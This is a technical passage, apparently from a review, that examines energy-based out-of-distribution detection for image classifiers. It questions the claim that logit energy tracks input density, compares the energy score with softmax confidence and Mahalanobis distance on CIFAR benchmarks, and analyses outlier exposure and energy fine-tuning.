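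A later version of the paper replaces the derivation with an argument from the training loss, but its conclusion still calls the scores "provably aligned with the density of inputs". Other work has adopted the claim, including *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022).

The training loss cannot support it alone. For an image x with correct class y, the cross-entropy loss is

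−log p(y|x) = −f_y(x) + log Σ exp(f_i(x)).

As with JEM's logits, adding any number c(x) to all the logits of x leaves this loss unchanged but changes the energy by −c(x). The table gives an example with two inputs and three classes.

| Input | Logits | Class probabilities | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 2, 1 | 0.976, 0.018, 0.007 | 6.02 |
| A, with 5 subtracted from each logit | 1, −3, −4 | 0.976, 0.018, 0.007 | 1.02 |
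| B | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 2.41 |

A scores above B with its original logits and below B with the shifted ones.

This freedom has no limit. For any function s(x), adding s(x) + E(x) to each logit makes the energy score equal to s(x). Choosing s(x) = 0 turns the logits into log probabilities and gives every input a score of zero, for an AUROC of 0.5. A conference reviewer of the paper by Liu and colleagues suggested trying log scores in place of logits, which would have had this result. Grathwohl and colleagues had already noted the "extra degree of freedom" in the logits. JEM uses a density term to constrain it, but an ordinary classifier has no such term.

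*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) gives an example in which the density is known. In its one-dimensional form, P is an equal mixture of two classes, Gaussians with standard deviation 1 centred at 2 and −2. If the logits are −(x − 2)²/2 and −(x + 2)²/2, the energy score equals the log density up to a constant. When expanded, both logits contain the term −x²/2. Dropping it leaves 2x − 2 and −2x − 2, which give the same class probabilities and are the logits a single linear layer would compute.

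The linear version wrongly scores distant inputs higher than typical ones. Moving from x = 2, the centre of a class, to x = 10, where P almost never produces inputs, lowers the first score from 0 to −32 but raises the linear one from 2 to 18. Against outside inputs near 10, the exact density therefore has an AUROC of 1 and the linear energy an AUROC of 0. Against outside inputs near 0, halfway between the classes, the linear energy does better, with an AUROC of 1 compared with about 0.95 for the density. This is because the linear energy is lowest at 0, whereas the density is lower in the outer tails of P than at 0.

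### What architecture and optimisation may contribute

A real network does not pick c(x) arbitrarily. Liu and colleagues argue in the later version that training pushes down the energy of in-distribution images, because the energy is close to minus the logit of the correct class. This is partly right. If a small gradient step could act on the logits directly, it would change the energy score in proportion to

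p_y − Σ p_i²,

where p_y is the probability of the correct class. The difference is never negative when the correct class is already the most probable. For input B it is 0.15 if the first class is correct, but −0.42 if the third is, and then the step raises the energy. Training therefore tends to lower the energy of images that the network classifies correctly, by less and less as its confidence approaches 1. What happens to the energy of a house number depends on how the network generalises.

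The same gradient step leaves the mean of the logits unchanged, since it raises the correct logit by as much as it lowers the others in total. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) correspondingly derives that, in ideal arithmetic, the cross-entropy loss gives no gradient to the average of the last layer's weights over the classes. Weight decay, which is commonly used in training and shrinks all weights a little at each step, would then pull this average towards zero.

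Suppose that it gets there, and that the layer has no bias terms. The logits of every image now sum to zero, so c(x) is no longer free. But the energy score becomes

−E(x) = −(1/K) Σ log p(y = i|x),

which depends on the class probabilities alone. For input A, centring the logits gives 3, −1 and −2 and a score of 3.02. In this idealised case the logit energy has no separate information about the density of images. It differs from softmax confidence in how it summarises the class probabilities, with much more weight on how improbable the losing classes are. Actual networks may stay some way from this case, because rounding errors and optimisers that rescale each weight's gradient separately can both disturb the average.

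An experiment by Liu and colleagues is consistent with this. They divided the logits by a temperature T before computing the energy, and FPR95 on CIFAR-10 got worse as T rose from 1 to 1,000. At high temperatures, the score T·log Σ exp(f_i/T) approaches the mean logit plus a constant, so it depends much less on the gaps between the logits, which training adjusts.

A more plausible explanation for why the score often works is that unfamiliar images produce weak logits. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, call this the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that existing methods detect a new kind of object by the absence of familiar features. If so, the energy score should work well when outside images lack the features the classifier uses, and badly when they contain many of them. Large logits can also have causes unrelated to the image. *TriScore* (2026) observes that some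 classes receive systematically larger logits on in-distribution data even when the evidence for them is no stronger, and it subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

A classifier can be built so that its energy has a density interpretation. Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, accept that the ordinary energy score "does not necessarily reflect the log-likelihood". They scale the network's features and the weight vector of each class to length 1. The energy then ranks inputs by the density of their features if the features of each class follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is symmetric around a mean direction, and the concentration is the same for every class.

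With ImageNet as P, this method had a mean FPR95 of 15.27% on three far datasets, compared with 38.39% for the energy of an ordinary classifier. Its score can be interpreted as a density only if the features have the assumed distribution. Training does not ensure this, because it maximises only the probability of the correct class given the features. Even if the assumption holds, the density is over features rather than images, and the network may give very different images the same features.

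### Softmax confidence and energy on CIFAR-10

A score can detect outside inputs well without being a density, so the logit energy may still be useful even though the theoretical argument for it fails. Liu and colleagues tested it on a WideResNet that misclassified 5.16% of CIFAR-10 test images. The six out-distributions were SVHN, Textures, Places365, two versions of LSUN, and iSUN, a set of scene photographs from research on where people look. The table also gives the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which is close to the average precision used by Elflein and colleagues.

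| Out-distribution | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, energy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy | AUPR, softmax | AUPR, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN | 56.03% | 33.68% | 0.8983 | 0.9262 | 97.74% | 98.27% |
| Places365 | 59.48% | 40.14% | 0.8820 | 0.8989 | 97.10% | 97.30% |
| Textures | 59.28% | 52.79% | 0.8850 | 0.8522 | 97.16% | 95.41% |
| SVHN | 48.49% | 35.59% | 0.9189 | 0.9096 | 98.27% | 97.64% |
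| LSUN, cropped | 30.80% | 8.26% | 0.9565 | 0.9835 | 99.13% | 99.66% |
| LSUN, resized | 52.15% | 27.58% | 0.9137 | 0.9424 | 98.12% | 98.67% |
| Mean | 51.04% | 33.01% | 0.9090 | 0.9188 | 97.92% | 97.83% |

The energy score has a lower FPR95 than softmax confidence on all six datasets, and its mean FPR95 is 18 percentage points lower, the figure given in the paper's abstract. But softmax confidence has a higher AUROC on Textures and SVHN, and a slightly higher mean AUPR.

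These results come from one trained network and are averaged over ten random batches of test images. The 0.009 difference in AUROC on SVHN is small enough that it might disappear if the network were retrained. The difference on Textures is more than three times as large.

### How FPR95 and AUROC can disagree

If one score has the better FPR95 and another the better AUROC, their ROC curves must cross.

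The AUROC is the mean of r(y) over the outside inputs y, where r(y) is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than y. FPR95 is roughly the share of outside inputs for which r(y) is below 0.95. An accepted outside input with r(y) = 0.1 counts the same towards FPR95 as one with r(y) = 0.9, but it lowers the AUROC much more.

Suppose one score gives half of the outside inputs r(y) = 1 and the other half r(y) = 0.8. Its FPR95 is 50% and its AUROC is 0.90. A second score gives 70% of them r(y) = 1 and 30% r(y) = 0.6. Its FPR95 is better, at 30%, because it accepts fewer outside inputs, but its AUROC is worse, at 0.88, because it ranks the accepted ones higher.

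This happened on Textures, according to the published figures. The images that a detector rejects at the FPR95 threshold have r(y) between 0.95 and 1, which lets us bound the average r(y) of the images it accepts. That average is between 0.72 and 0.76 for the energy and between 0.81 and 0.84 for softmax confidence. The energy accepted fewer Textures images than softmax confidence did (53% instead of 59%), but the images it accepted ranked as more typical of CIFAR-10, with each score's accepted images ranked by that score.

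For an operator willing to reject 5% of legitimate inputs, energy is the better score on both Textures and SVHN. An operator more concerned about outside inputs with very high scores may set a stricter threshold. Softmax confidence does better at some such threshold, though the two summary numbers do not determine which one. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) notes that researchers usually treat AUROC as the main measure, but *OOD-RL-Bench* found detectors with a useful AUROC on some kinds of anomaly and weak results at the FPR95 threshold.

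AUROC and FPR95 can also conflict in the other direction. When Liu and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution, the energy had the better AUROC on SVHN (0.740 against 0.714) but the worse FPR95 (85.8% against 84.6%).

### How much Textures it takes to reverse the ranking

Softmax confidence has a worse FPR95 than the energy score on all six datasets, so no reweighting of them can put it ahead on that metric. Reweighting can put it ahead on AUROC, because it has the higher AUROC on at least one dataset and, by the mixture rule, a score's AUROC against a mixture is the weighted average of its AUROCs against the parts.

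Leave Textures out for a moment and give the other five datasets equal weight. The mean AUROC is 0.9139 for softmax confidence and 0.9321 for the energy, a lead of 0.0182 for the energy. On Textures, softmax confidence leads by 0.0328. If a share w of the outside inputs comes from Textures, the two scores tie when

0.0328·w = 0.0182·(1 − w),

which gives w = 0.357. Once Textures makes up more than about 36% of the outside inputs, softmax confidence has the higher AUROC. In the published average its share is one sixth, or about 17%.

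A less deliberate change in the weights also puts softmax confidence ahead. Four of the six datasets (iSUN, Places365 and both versions of LSUN) consist of photographs of scenes, and the energy has the higher AUROC on all four. Softmax confidence has the higher AUROC on the other two, which contain textures and digits. Averaging the four scene datasets first, and then weighting scenes, textures and digits equally, gives an average AUROC of 0.906 for softmax confidence and 0.900 for the energy. Neither weighting is correct in general. For a camera whose unfamiliar inputs are mostly scenes, the original average would be more appropriate than the revised one.

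The energy score can detect textures well with some training sets. In the ImageNet tests by Burapacheep and Li, the energy of an ordinary classifier did much better than softmax confidence on Textures, with an AUROC of 0.883 against 0.801. It also did better on the two other far datasets. But it did slightly worse on NINCO, a dataset of images close in subject to ImageNet's classes, with an AUROC of 0.797 against 0.800 and an FPR95 of 60.6% against 56.9%.

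### A distance score with the opposite strengths

Liu and colleagues also compared the energy score with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features (the inputs to the network's last layer) are from the nearest class average. Deviations count more in directions where the training features vary little. The next table gives AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100.

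| Out-distribution | CIFAR-10, energy | CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100, energy | CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 0.852 | 0.973 | 0.763 | 0.906 |
| SVHN | 0.910 | 0.976 | 0.740 | 0.860 |
| Places365 | 0.899 | 0.846 | 0.754 | 0.679 |
| LSUN, cropped | 0.984 | 0.942 | 0.935 | 0.697 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.942 | 0.932 | 0.792 | 0.960 |
| iSUN | 0.926 | 0.927 | 0.789 | 0.946 |
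| Mean | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.796 | 0.841 |

For the CIFAR-10 network, the Mahalanobis distance does much better than the energy score on Textures and clearly worse on Places365. The Mahalanobis distance has the better mean AUROC, but the energy score has the better mean FPR95 (33.0% against 37.1%). Which score ranks first on average therefore depends on the metric.

The CIFAR-100 columns show a sharper reversal, where the energy score leads the Mahalanobis distance by 0.24 on cropped LSUN images but trails it by 0.17 on resized ones. Both sets come from the same collection of scenes, so the difference must come mainly from the cropping and resizing. *OpenOOD v1.5* later excluded the resized version because of its artifacts.

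The comparison is not entirely even, since the Mahalanobis method has settings to tune, sometimes with extra data, and the energy score has none.

If scores worked well because they were close to a density, a score more closely tied to a density should outperform others more consistently. Morteza and Li constructed such a score by assuming that the features of each class follow a Gaussian, with the same covariance for every class. They replaced the logits with minus half the squared Mahalanobis distances to the class averages and took the log-sum-exp. Under their assumption, the score ranks inputs exactly as the density of their features does.

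Morteza and Li's score had a mean FPR95 of 57.0% on the same six datasets with CIFAR-100 as P, compared with 73.6% for the logit energy. With CIFAR-10 as P, it did worse than the logit energy, at 37.2% compared with 33.0%. In both cases its results were almost the same as those of the plain Mahalanobis distance, which has no exact density interpretation.

### The comparison with generative models

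Liu and colleagues also compare the logit energy with models that estimate densities, but their table for this comparison contains a mismatch. The figures for Glow and for IGEBM, the energy model by Du and Mordatch, come from the JEM paper, which evaluates each model with several scores. The table below gives the AUROCs on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and CelebA, in that order. The Glow model was trained with class labels, so it can also produce class probabilities.

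| Model | Figures in Liu and colleagues | Density in Grathwohl and colleagues | Softmax confidence in Grathwohl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow with class labels | 0.64, 0.65, 0.54 | 0.07, 0.51, 0.53 | 0.64, 0.65, 0.54 |
| IGEBM | 0.43, 0.54, 0.69 | 0.63, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.43, 0.54, 0.69 |

The figures match the softmax confidence of these models, not their densities. They therefore hide how badly Glow's density fails on SVHN, and they make IGEBM look worse than chance on that dataset, although its density does somewhat better than chance.

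Correcting the rows would not change the main result, because the logit energy's AUROCs of 0.91, 0.87 and 0.78 exceed the density figures of both models, as well as JEM's density figures, which the table labels correctly. But the paper's statement that the energy outperforms the hybrid models is too strong. JEM's softmax confidence has AUROCs of 0.89, 0.87 and 0.79, so the energy's AUROC is higher on SVHN, equal on CIFAR-100 and 0.01 lower on CelebA.

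One of the conference reviewers asked why JEM's log density reaches only 0.67 on SVHN when the energy of an ordinary classifier reaches 0.91. JEM's log density is the same log-sum-exp of the logits, minus a constant, so the formula cannot explain the gap. The networks were trained differently, and the one that was not trained to fit a density detects SVHN better. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that the logit energy works because it is aligned with the input density. Another reviewer asked whether a score aligned with the density would also inherit the failures of density models on simple images, in which case real alignment would be a reason to worry about the score.

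### Directions that the last layer ignores

The logit energy also depends on how much of the image reaches the logits. In 2025, Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, in *FEVER-OOD*, analysed the last layer of the classifier. That layer multiplies the feature vector h(x) by a matrix of weights W to produce the logits:

f(x) = Wᵀh(x).

If a change δ to the features h(x) satisfies Wᵀδ = 0, the logits stay the same and so does the energy, however large δ is. These δ form the null space of Wᵀ, whose dimension is the number of features minus the rank of W. The rank cannot exceed the number of classes. The WideResNet in the CIFAR-10 experiments has 128 features and 10 classes, so its features can change in at least 118 independent directions without changing the energy.

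For example, suppose a layer has three features and two classes, and its two logits equal the first two features. The feature vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 50) then both give logits of 3 and 1 and an energy score of 3.13. A detector that measured distances between feature vectors would easily separate them.

Like the energy, softmax confidence, the largest logit and any other score computed from the logits are unaffected by changes in the null space, a limitation that *CORE* (2026) also describes. The null space can therefore explain why a feature-based score such as the Mahalanobis distance sometimes beats the energy, but not why softmax confidence does.

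Isaac-Medina and colleagues identify a second weakness in directions where moving the features has a small but non-zero effect on the logits. The smallest non-zero singular value of W is the smallest factor by which W scales a vector perpendicular to its null space. If this value is 0.01, moving the features 10 units in the corresponding direction changes the logits by a vector of length 0.1 and the energy by at most 0.1.

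This argument minimises the change in the logits as a stand-in for the change in the energy, but the logits can change while the energy stays the same. For example, swapping logits of 3 and 1 changes the predicted class but not the energy. Even with no null space, the energy reduces the feature vector to one number, so its level sets in a space of 128 features normally have 127 dimensions.

The proposed remedy adds a linear layer that reduces the features to a smaller number r before the last layer. It also adds a penalty of λ/σ_min to the training loss to discourage directions with little effect, where σ_min is the smallest singular value and λ is a chosen weight. Isaac-Medina and colleagues added both to detectors that also train on artificial outliers, so their results do not show how well the plain logit energy performs.

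For one such detector, VOS, with CIFAR-10 as P, the best version had 96 features and the penalty. It lowered FPR95 from 33.7% to 28.2% and raised AUROC from 0.922 to 0.948, averaged over five out-distributions and five training runs. FPR95 fell from 30.0% to 17.7% on iSUN and from 50.1% to 40.9% on Textures, but rose from 39.2% to 41.9% on SVHN, where it varied greatly between runs.

A smaller null space may not have produced the gain. Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, so the combined map from the original 128 features to the 10 logits still has a null space of at least 118 dimensions. The extra layer only moves the loss of information one step earlier. It may help for other reasons, for example because VOS generates its artificial outliers in the feature space, which now has fewer dimensions.

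The most direct test is to reduce the features to ten, so that the last layer can have no null space. On CIFAR-10, this made VOS worse than the unmodified detector, raising its mean FPR95 to 37.6% and lowering its classification accuracy from 94.8% to 92.0%. When the singular-value penalty was also applied, training became unstable, and the supplement to *FEVER-OOD* gives a mean accuracy of 58% with a standard deviation of 39 points.

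Removing the null space worked better for Dream-OOD, a detector that generates its artificial outliers as images. With CIFAR-100 as P, reducing the features from 512 to 100 lowered the mean FPR95 from 51.0% to 42.8%. With a hundred ImageNet classes as P, the same reduction plus the penalty lowered it from 39.3% to 36.5%. About three quarters of this improvement came from Textures, where FPR95 fell by 8.4 points. It fell by less than one point on each of the scene datasets, Places365 and SUN.

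## Teaching the energy function with sample outliers

A detector can also learn from auxiliary outliers, which are example inputs from outside the training distribution. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced the general method, outlier exposure, in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). It adds a second term to the usual training loss:

loss on training data + λ · loss on auxiliary outliers,

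where λ sets the weight of the second term. For a classifier, the second term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability, so training lowers the softmax confidence of the outliers. The designer rarely knows which foreign inputs a system will meet, so the auxiliary outliers have to come from other distributions than the test inputs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich found that what the network learns from them carries over to out-distributions it has never seen. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the method also improved detection with density models and with language models.

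### Energy fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues applied the idea to the logit energy. They took a trained classifier and continued training it for ten epochs on the classification loss plus 0.1 times

mean of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² over training images + mean of max(0, m_out − E(x))² over auxiliary outliers.

Both terms are squared hinge losses, which are zero on one side of a threshold (the margin) and grow with the square of the distance beyond it. The first penalises training images with energy above m_in, and the second penalises outliers with energy below m_out. For CIFAR-10, m_in was −23 and m_out was −5.

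Before fine-tuning, the CIFAR-10 image in the earlier example had an energy of −11.19, so its penalty would be 11.81², or about 139. An outlier with the house number's energy of −7.11 would have a penalty of 2.11², or about 4.5. If these values are typical, fine-tuning at first mostly lowers the energy of the training images.

The hinge losses constrain the energy of training images and auxiliary outliers, which the classification loss alone does not determine. The energy of any other image depends on how the network generalises.

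The auxiliary outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, excluding images that appear in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues chose the margins that gave the lowest FPR95 on validation data, and they fine-tuned each model once, with a fixed random seed.

With CIFAR-10 as P, fine-tuning lowered the mean FPR95 over the six test datasets from 33.01% to 3.32% and raised the mean AUROC from 0.919 to 0.989. Outlier exposure reached an FPR95 of 8.53%. The classification error rate was 5.16% before fine-tuning and 4.87% after, so fine-tuning did not harm classification.

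With CIFAR-100 as P, the gains were much less even.

| Out-distribution | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.740 | 0.954 | 85.8% | 29.0% |
| Places365 | 0.754 | 0.897 | 80.6% | 51.2% |
| Textures | 0.763 | 0.874 | 79.4% | 57.0% |
| LSUN, cropped | 0.935 | 0.970 | 35.3% | 16.0% |
| LSUN, resized | 0.792 | 0.820 | 79.5% | 64.8% |
| iSUN | 0.789 | 0.794 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
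| Mean | 0.796 | 0.885 | 73.6% | 47.6% |

On iSUN, FPR95 fell by 14 points, but AUROC barely changed. The fine-tuned detector accepts fewer iSUN images, but it ranks those it accepts as more typical of CIFAR-100 than the ones accepted before fine-tuning.

The Mahalanobis distance, computed from the classifier's features before fine-tuning, did much better on iSUN and the resized LSUN images. Those features therefore contained enough information to detect both datasets, but fine-tuning on Tiny Images did not make the energy reflect that information.

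### The best score against one known Q

The Neyman–Pearson lemma helps explain why the gains depend on the outliers. Suppose that all foreign inputs come from one known distribution Q with density q, and that the designer sets the share of P's inputs the detector may reject. By the lemma, no rule with that share catches more of Q's inputs than the rule that rejects where p(x)/q(x) is lowest. Rejecting an input x adds p(x) to the false alarms and q(x) to the foreign inputs caught, so the designer should first reject the inputs where q(x) is largest relative to p(x).

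In the following example there are four possible inputs and two candidate out-distributions.

| Input | p | q₁ | q₂ | p/q₁ | p/q₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.00 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

The first ratio ranks the inputs A, B, C, D from highest to lowest, and the second ranks them C, B, D, A. With the same P, a detector built for Q₁ accepts A first, while a detector built for Q₂ rejects it first.

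The score p/q₁ has an AUROC of 0.81 against Q₁ but only 0.41 against Q₂. The score p/q₂ has an AUROC of 0.62 against Q₂ and 0.47 against Q₁. Each score is optimal for its own out-distribution but worse than chance on the other. Zhang and colleagues point out that likelihood ratios in general are optimal only if the designer has specified the right alternative.

### What the ideal fine-tuned energy measures

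Energy fine-tuning never computes p or q, but Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved that its ideal result ranks inputs by this ratio. Let Q be the distribution of the auxiliary outliers, and let π(x) be the probability that x came from P if P and Q supply inputs equally often:

π(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

A network that minimises the expected loss then has the score

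−E(x) = π(x)·(m_out − m_in) − m_out.

To see why, consider one input x with an energy between the margins. Its expected hinge loss is proportional to

π(x)·(E(x) − m_in)² + (1 − π(x))·(m_out − E(x))²,

which is smallest when E(x) is the weighted average π(x)·m_in + (1 − π(x))·m_out. The classification loss does not get in the way, because the network can reach any energy by shifting all the logits of x together.

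With the CIFAR-10 margins, the ideal score is 5 + 18π(x). It is close to 23 for an input that almost certainly came from the training distribution, 14 for one equally likely to have come from either source, and close to 5 for an almost certain outlier. If Q₁ from the example supplied the outliers, input A would score 19.4 and input D about 7.6.

Since π(x) rises with p(x)/q(x), the ideal detector ranks inputs exactly as an ideal binary classifier that separates training images from auxiliary outliers would. The detector's score no longer estimates the log density of P, and a different choice of outliers gives a different ranking.

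The theorem assumes a perfectly trained network and covers only inputs that P or Q can produce. For an input that neither can produce, the ratio is 0/0 and the loss does not constrain the energy. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend an auxiliary distribution that covers every possible input, but no collection of photographs covers them all.

They also show that scoring by density is a special case of scoring by p/q. If q is uniform over all images, p/q ranks inputs as p does, so an exact density is the best score against random pixel values. A binary classifier they trained to tell CIFAR-10 from such noise separated the two perfectly, but its AUROC was 0.71 on SVHN, 0.47 on CIFAR-100 and 0.35 on CelebA. This also clarifies Le Lan and Dinh's objection that density depends on the scale of the inputs, since a distribution uniform on one pixel scale is not uniform on another.

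Outlier exposure has a different ideal score. If c(x) is the largest class probability that an ideal classifier without outliers would give, the softmax confidence after outlier exposure is

π(x)·(c(x) − 1/K) + 1/K,

where K is the number of classes. This combines the evidence about the source of x with the classifier's certainty about its class.

After outlier exposure, a classifier's confidence can be low either because an input is an outlier or because its class is ambiguous. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country, with poker chips as the auxiliary outliers. One side of the coin is the same for every country, so an ideal classifier gives all countries equal probability for a photograph of that side. Outlier exposure trains the network to do the same for poker chips, so its confidence can't distinguish them from the common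 side of the coin, although an ideal fine-tuned energy score can.

### A density model trained to reject digits

Training on sample outliers can also correct a density model. Zhang and colleagues repeated their five PixelCNN++ runs on Fashion-MNIST with a loss that also lowered the likelihood of MNIST digits.

The AUROC on MNIST rose from 0.097 to 1.000. The average log-likelihood of held-out clothing images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562, a drop of about 0.02 bits per pixel if the figures are in natural logarithms. The architecture can therefore separate the two datasets, which supports Zhang and colleagues' view that the original failure was an estimation error.

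The experiment provides little evidence about other out-of-distribution inputs, because MNIST supplied both the training outliers and the test out-distribution. Zhang and colleagues report no results for a third dataset. The model could have reached its AUROC of 1.000 on digits by learning to reject anything that isn't clothing, or by learning to reject only white strokes on a black background.

### Outliers made from the training images

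A designer who has no suitable outliers can make some. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, altered the training images and fine-tuned a classifier to give the altered versions a higher energy. Their method, OEST, uses six transformations for CIFAR-10: blanking out a patch, shuffling patches, rotating the image, blurring it, adding noise, and applying a Sobel filter, which keeps mainly the edges.

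An improved version, OEST*, replaces the two margins with a loss that depends only on the difference in energy between an altered image x′ and a training image x. Training raises the average of

log σ((E(x′) − E(x))/β),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and β is a constant. Wu and colleagues prefer the difference because the normalising constant Z changes during fine-tuning, and it cancels when one energy is subtracted from the other.

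The ideal score under the new loss still depends on q, which is now the density of the altered images. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that this score is β·log(p(x)/q(x)) plus a constant. Suppose someone receives one image drawn from p and one drawn from q, in unknown order. The odds that the first came from p are the ratio p/q at the first image divided by the ratio at the second. The loss is lowest on average when the difference in scores is β times the logarithm of these odds. OEST* therefore has the same ideal ranking as the version with margins.

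Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned with each transformation separately. The table shows AUROCs for CIFAR-10 as P.

| Altered images used as outliers | CIFAR-100 | MNIST | SVHN | Textures | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary logit energy) | 0.864 | 0.943 | 0.918 | 0.895 | 0.893 |
| Noise | 0.837 | 0.855 | 0.878 | 0.931 | 0.881 |
| Blur | 0.900 | 0.972 | 0.998 | 0.922 | 0.920 |
| Blanked-out patch | 0.895 | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.938 | 0.948 |
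| Shuffled patches | 0.911 | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.976 | 0.965 |
| Rotation | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.992 | 0.977 | 0.938 |
| Sobel filter | 0.907 | 0.990 | 0.937 | 0.913 | 0.920 |
| All six | 0.915 | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.982 | 0.951 |

Blurred images work best against the house numbers in SVHN, blanked-out patches against the digits in MNIST, and shuffled patches against the scenes in Places365. Blur makes sense for SVHN because house numbers are smoother than CIFAR-10 photographs. Noisy images improve the result on Textures but make it worse on the other four datasets. The mixture of all six transformations does well on all five datasets, although single transformations beat it on MNIST, SVHN and Places365.

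With CIFAR-100 as P, OEST* raised the mean AUROC over six datasets from 0.802 to 0.880 but lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.791 to 0.752. Wu and colleagues suspect that some altered CIFAR-100 images resemble CIFAR-10 images too closely. The drop disappeared with deeper networks. On a ResNet-50, OEST* raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.823 to 0.946.

Wu and colleagues prove a guarantee for the method, but only under an assumption about the foreign inputs. The energy can change only at a limited rate across the feature space, so if a foreign image lies close enough to an altered image, and the altered image has a much higher energy than a training image, the foreign image must also have a higher energy than the training image. They acknowledge that a trained classifier may not meet this condition.

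VOS, which Isaac-Medina and colleagues modified, samples its artificial outliers from regions where the features of each class are rare. This relies on the assumption that out-of-distribution inputs will lie just outside the known classes. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, VOS had a mean AUROC of 0.898 with CIFAR-10 as P, about the same as the 0.900 for the ordinary logit energy. With CIFAR-100 as P, VOS had 0.812 and the logit energy 0.802.

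### Selecting outliers by their energy

Web image collections often include images from the known classes. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, warn that a model trained on such an unfiltered collection may overfit low-level differences between the datasets and neglect what the images show.

Peng and colleagues' method sorts the unlabelled images by energy score during training. After a warm-up period, it sets two thresholds from the scores of the labelled images. It adds unlabelled images above the upper threshold to the training set under the class the network predicts, treats those below the lower threshold as outliers, and discards the rest. It repeats the sorting every epoch, and at the end it trains the network again on the selected images. They report large improvements over earlier methods on two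 benchmarks built for this setting.

The selection relies on the energy score that it is supposed to improve. If the network gives an unfamiliar object a very high score, the method adds the image to the training set as a member of a known class, and further training would reinforce the mistake. Discarding uncertain images reduces wrong assignments, but it doesn't help when the network is confident in a wrong assignment.

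### How well broad outliers transfer

Auxiliary outliers don't have to come from a single narrow Q, and a broad collection can be a good hedge. In the example with four inputs, suppose the outliers come equally often from Q₁ and Q₂. The ideal score then has an AUROC of 0.74 against Q₁ and 0.59 against Q₂, not far below the best possible values of 0.81 and 0.62. But the same score ranks input B highest, so its AUROC is 0.15 against an out-distribution that produces only B.

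Liu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 support the defence, since Tiny Images outliers helped on all six test datasets. Bitterwolf and colleagues agree that a good auxiliary set should be large, varied and made up mainly of natural images. They tested the effect of changing the set, and the table gives the AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as P.

| Auxiliary outliers | Score | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
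| None | Softmax confidence | 0.935 | 0.857 | 0.896 |
| Tiny Images | Fine-tuned energy | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.938 |
| OpenImages | Fine-tuned energy | 0.969 | 0.999 | 0.769 |
| SVHN | Binary classifier | 1.000 | 0.651 | 0.552 |
| SVHN | Binary classifier combined with class probabilities | 1.000 | 0.821 | 0.885 |

OpenImages contains about nine million photographs, which Bitterwolf and colleagues shrank to the size of CIFAR images. Fine-tuning on these images still gave excellent results on house numbers and faces. On CIFAR-100, however, the fine-tuned energy did much worse than the softmax confidence of a network trained without outliers. The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the Tiny Images model is the one Liu and colleagues published and the others were trained somewhat differently.

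Tiny Images has an advantage here because of its origin, with breadth playing little part. Both CIFAR datasets are subsets of it, so even with the CIFAR images removed, the outliers come from the same source as the CIFAR-100 test images. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the better results to this shared source.

The creators of Tiny Images have since withdrawn the dataset because it contained offensive pictures. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich offer a cleaned subset of 300,000 images in their *outlier exposure* code repository. They also removed images that belong to CIFAR, Places or LSUN classes from this subset.

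In the SVHN rows, where the training outliers were narrow, the binary classifier detected house numbers perfectly but was close to chance on CIFAR-100 and had an AUROC of 0.37 on LSUN scenes. Bitterwolf and colleagues did not fine-tune an energy function on SVHN, but their theorem implies that its ideal ranking would be the same as the binary classifier's. Combining the binary classifier with class probabilities recovered much of the lost performance, because class probabilities depend less on which outliers the network was trained on.

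Even a varied collection of outliers can fail if it differs from the training data in some trivial way. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that when the outliers were resized with a different interpolation method, the network learned to recognise the resizing. It separated the two training sets perfectly but did not generalise to the test datasets.

In their comparison, changing the outliers also mattered more than changing the loss. With Tiny Images as the outliers, the mean FPR95 over seven test sets was 9.0% for the fine-tuned energy and 8.3% for outlier exposure. With OpenImages, it was 18.6% and 15.2%, again over seven test sets, six of which were the same.

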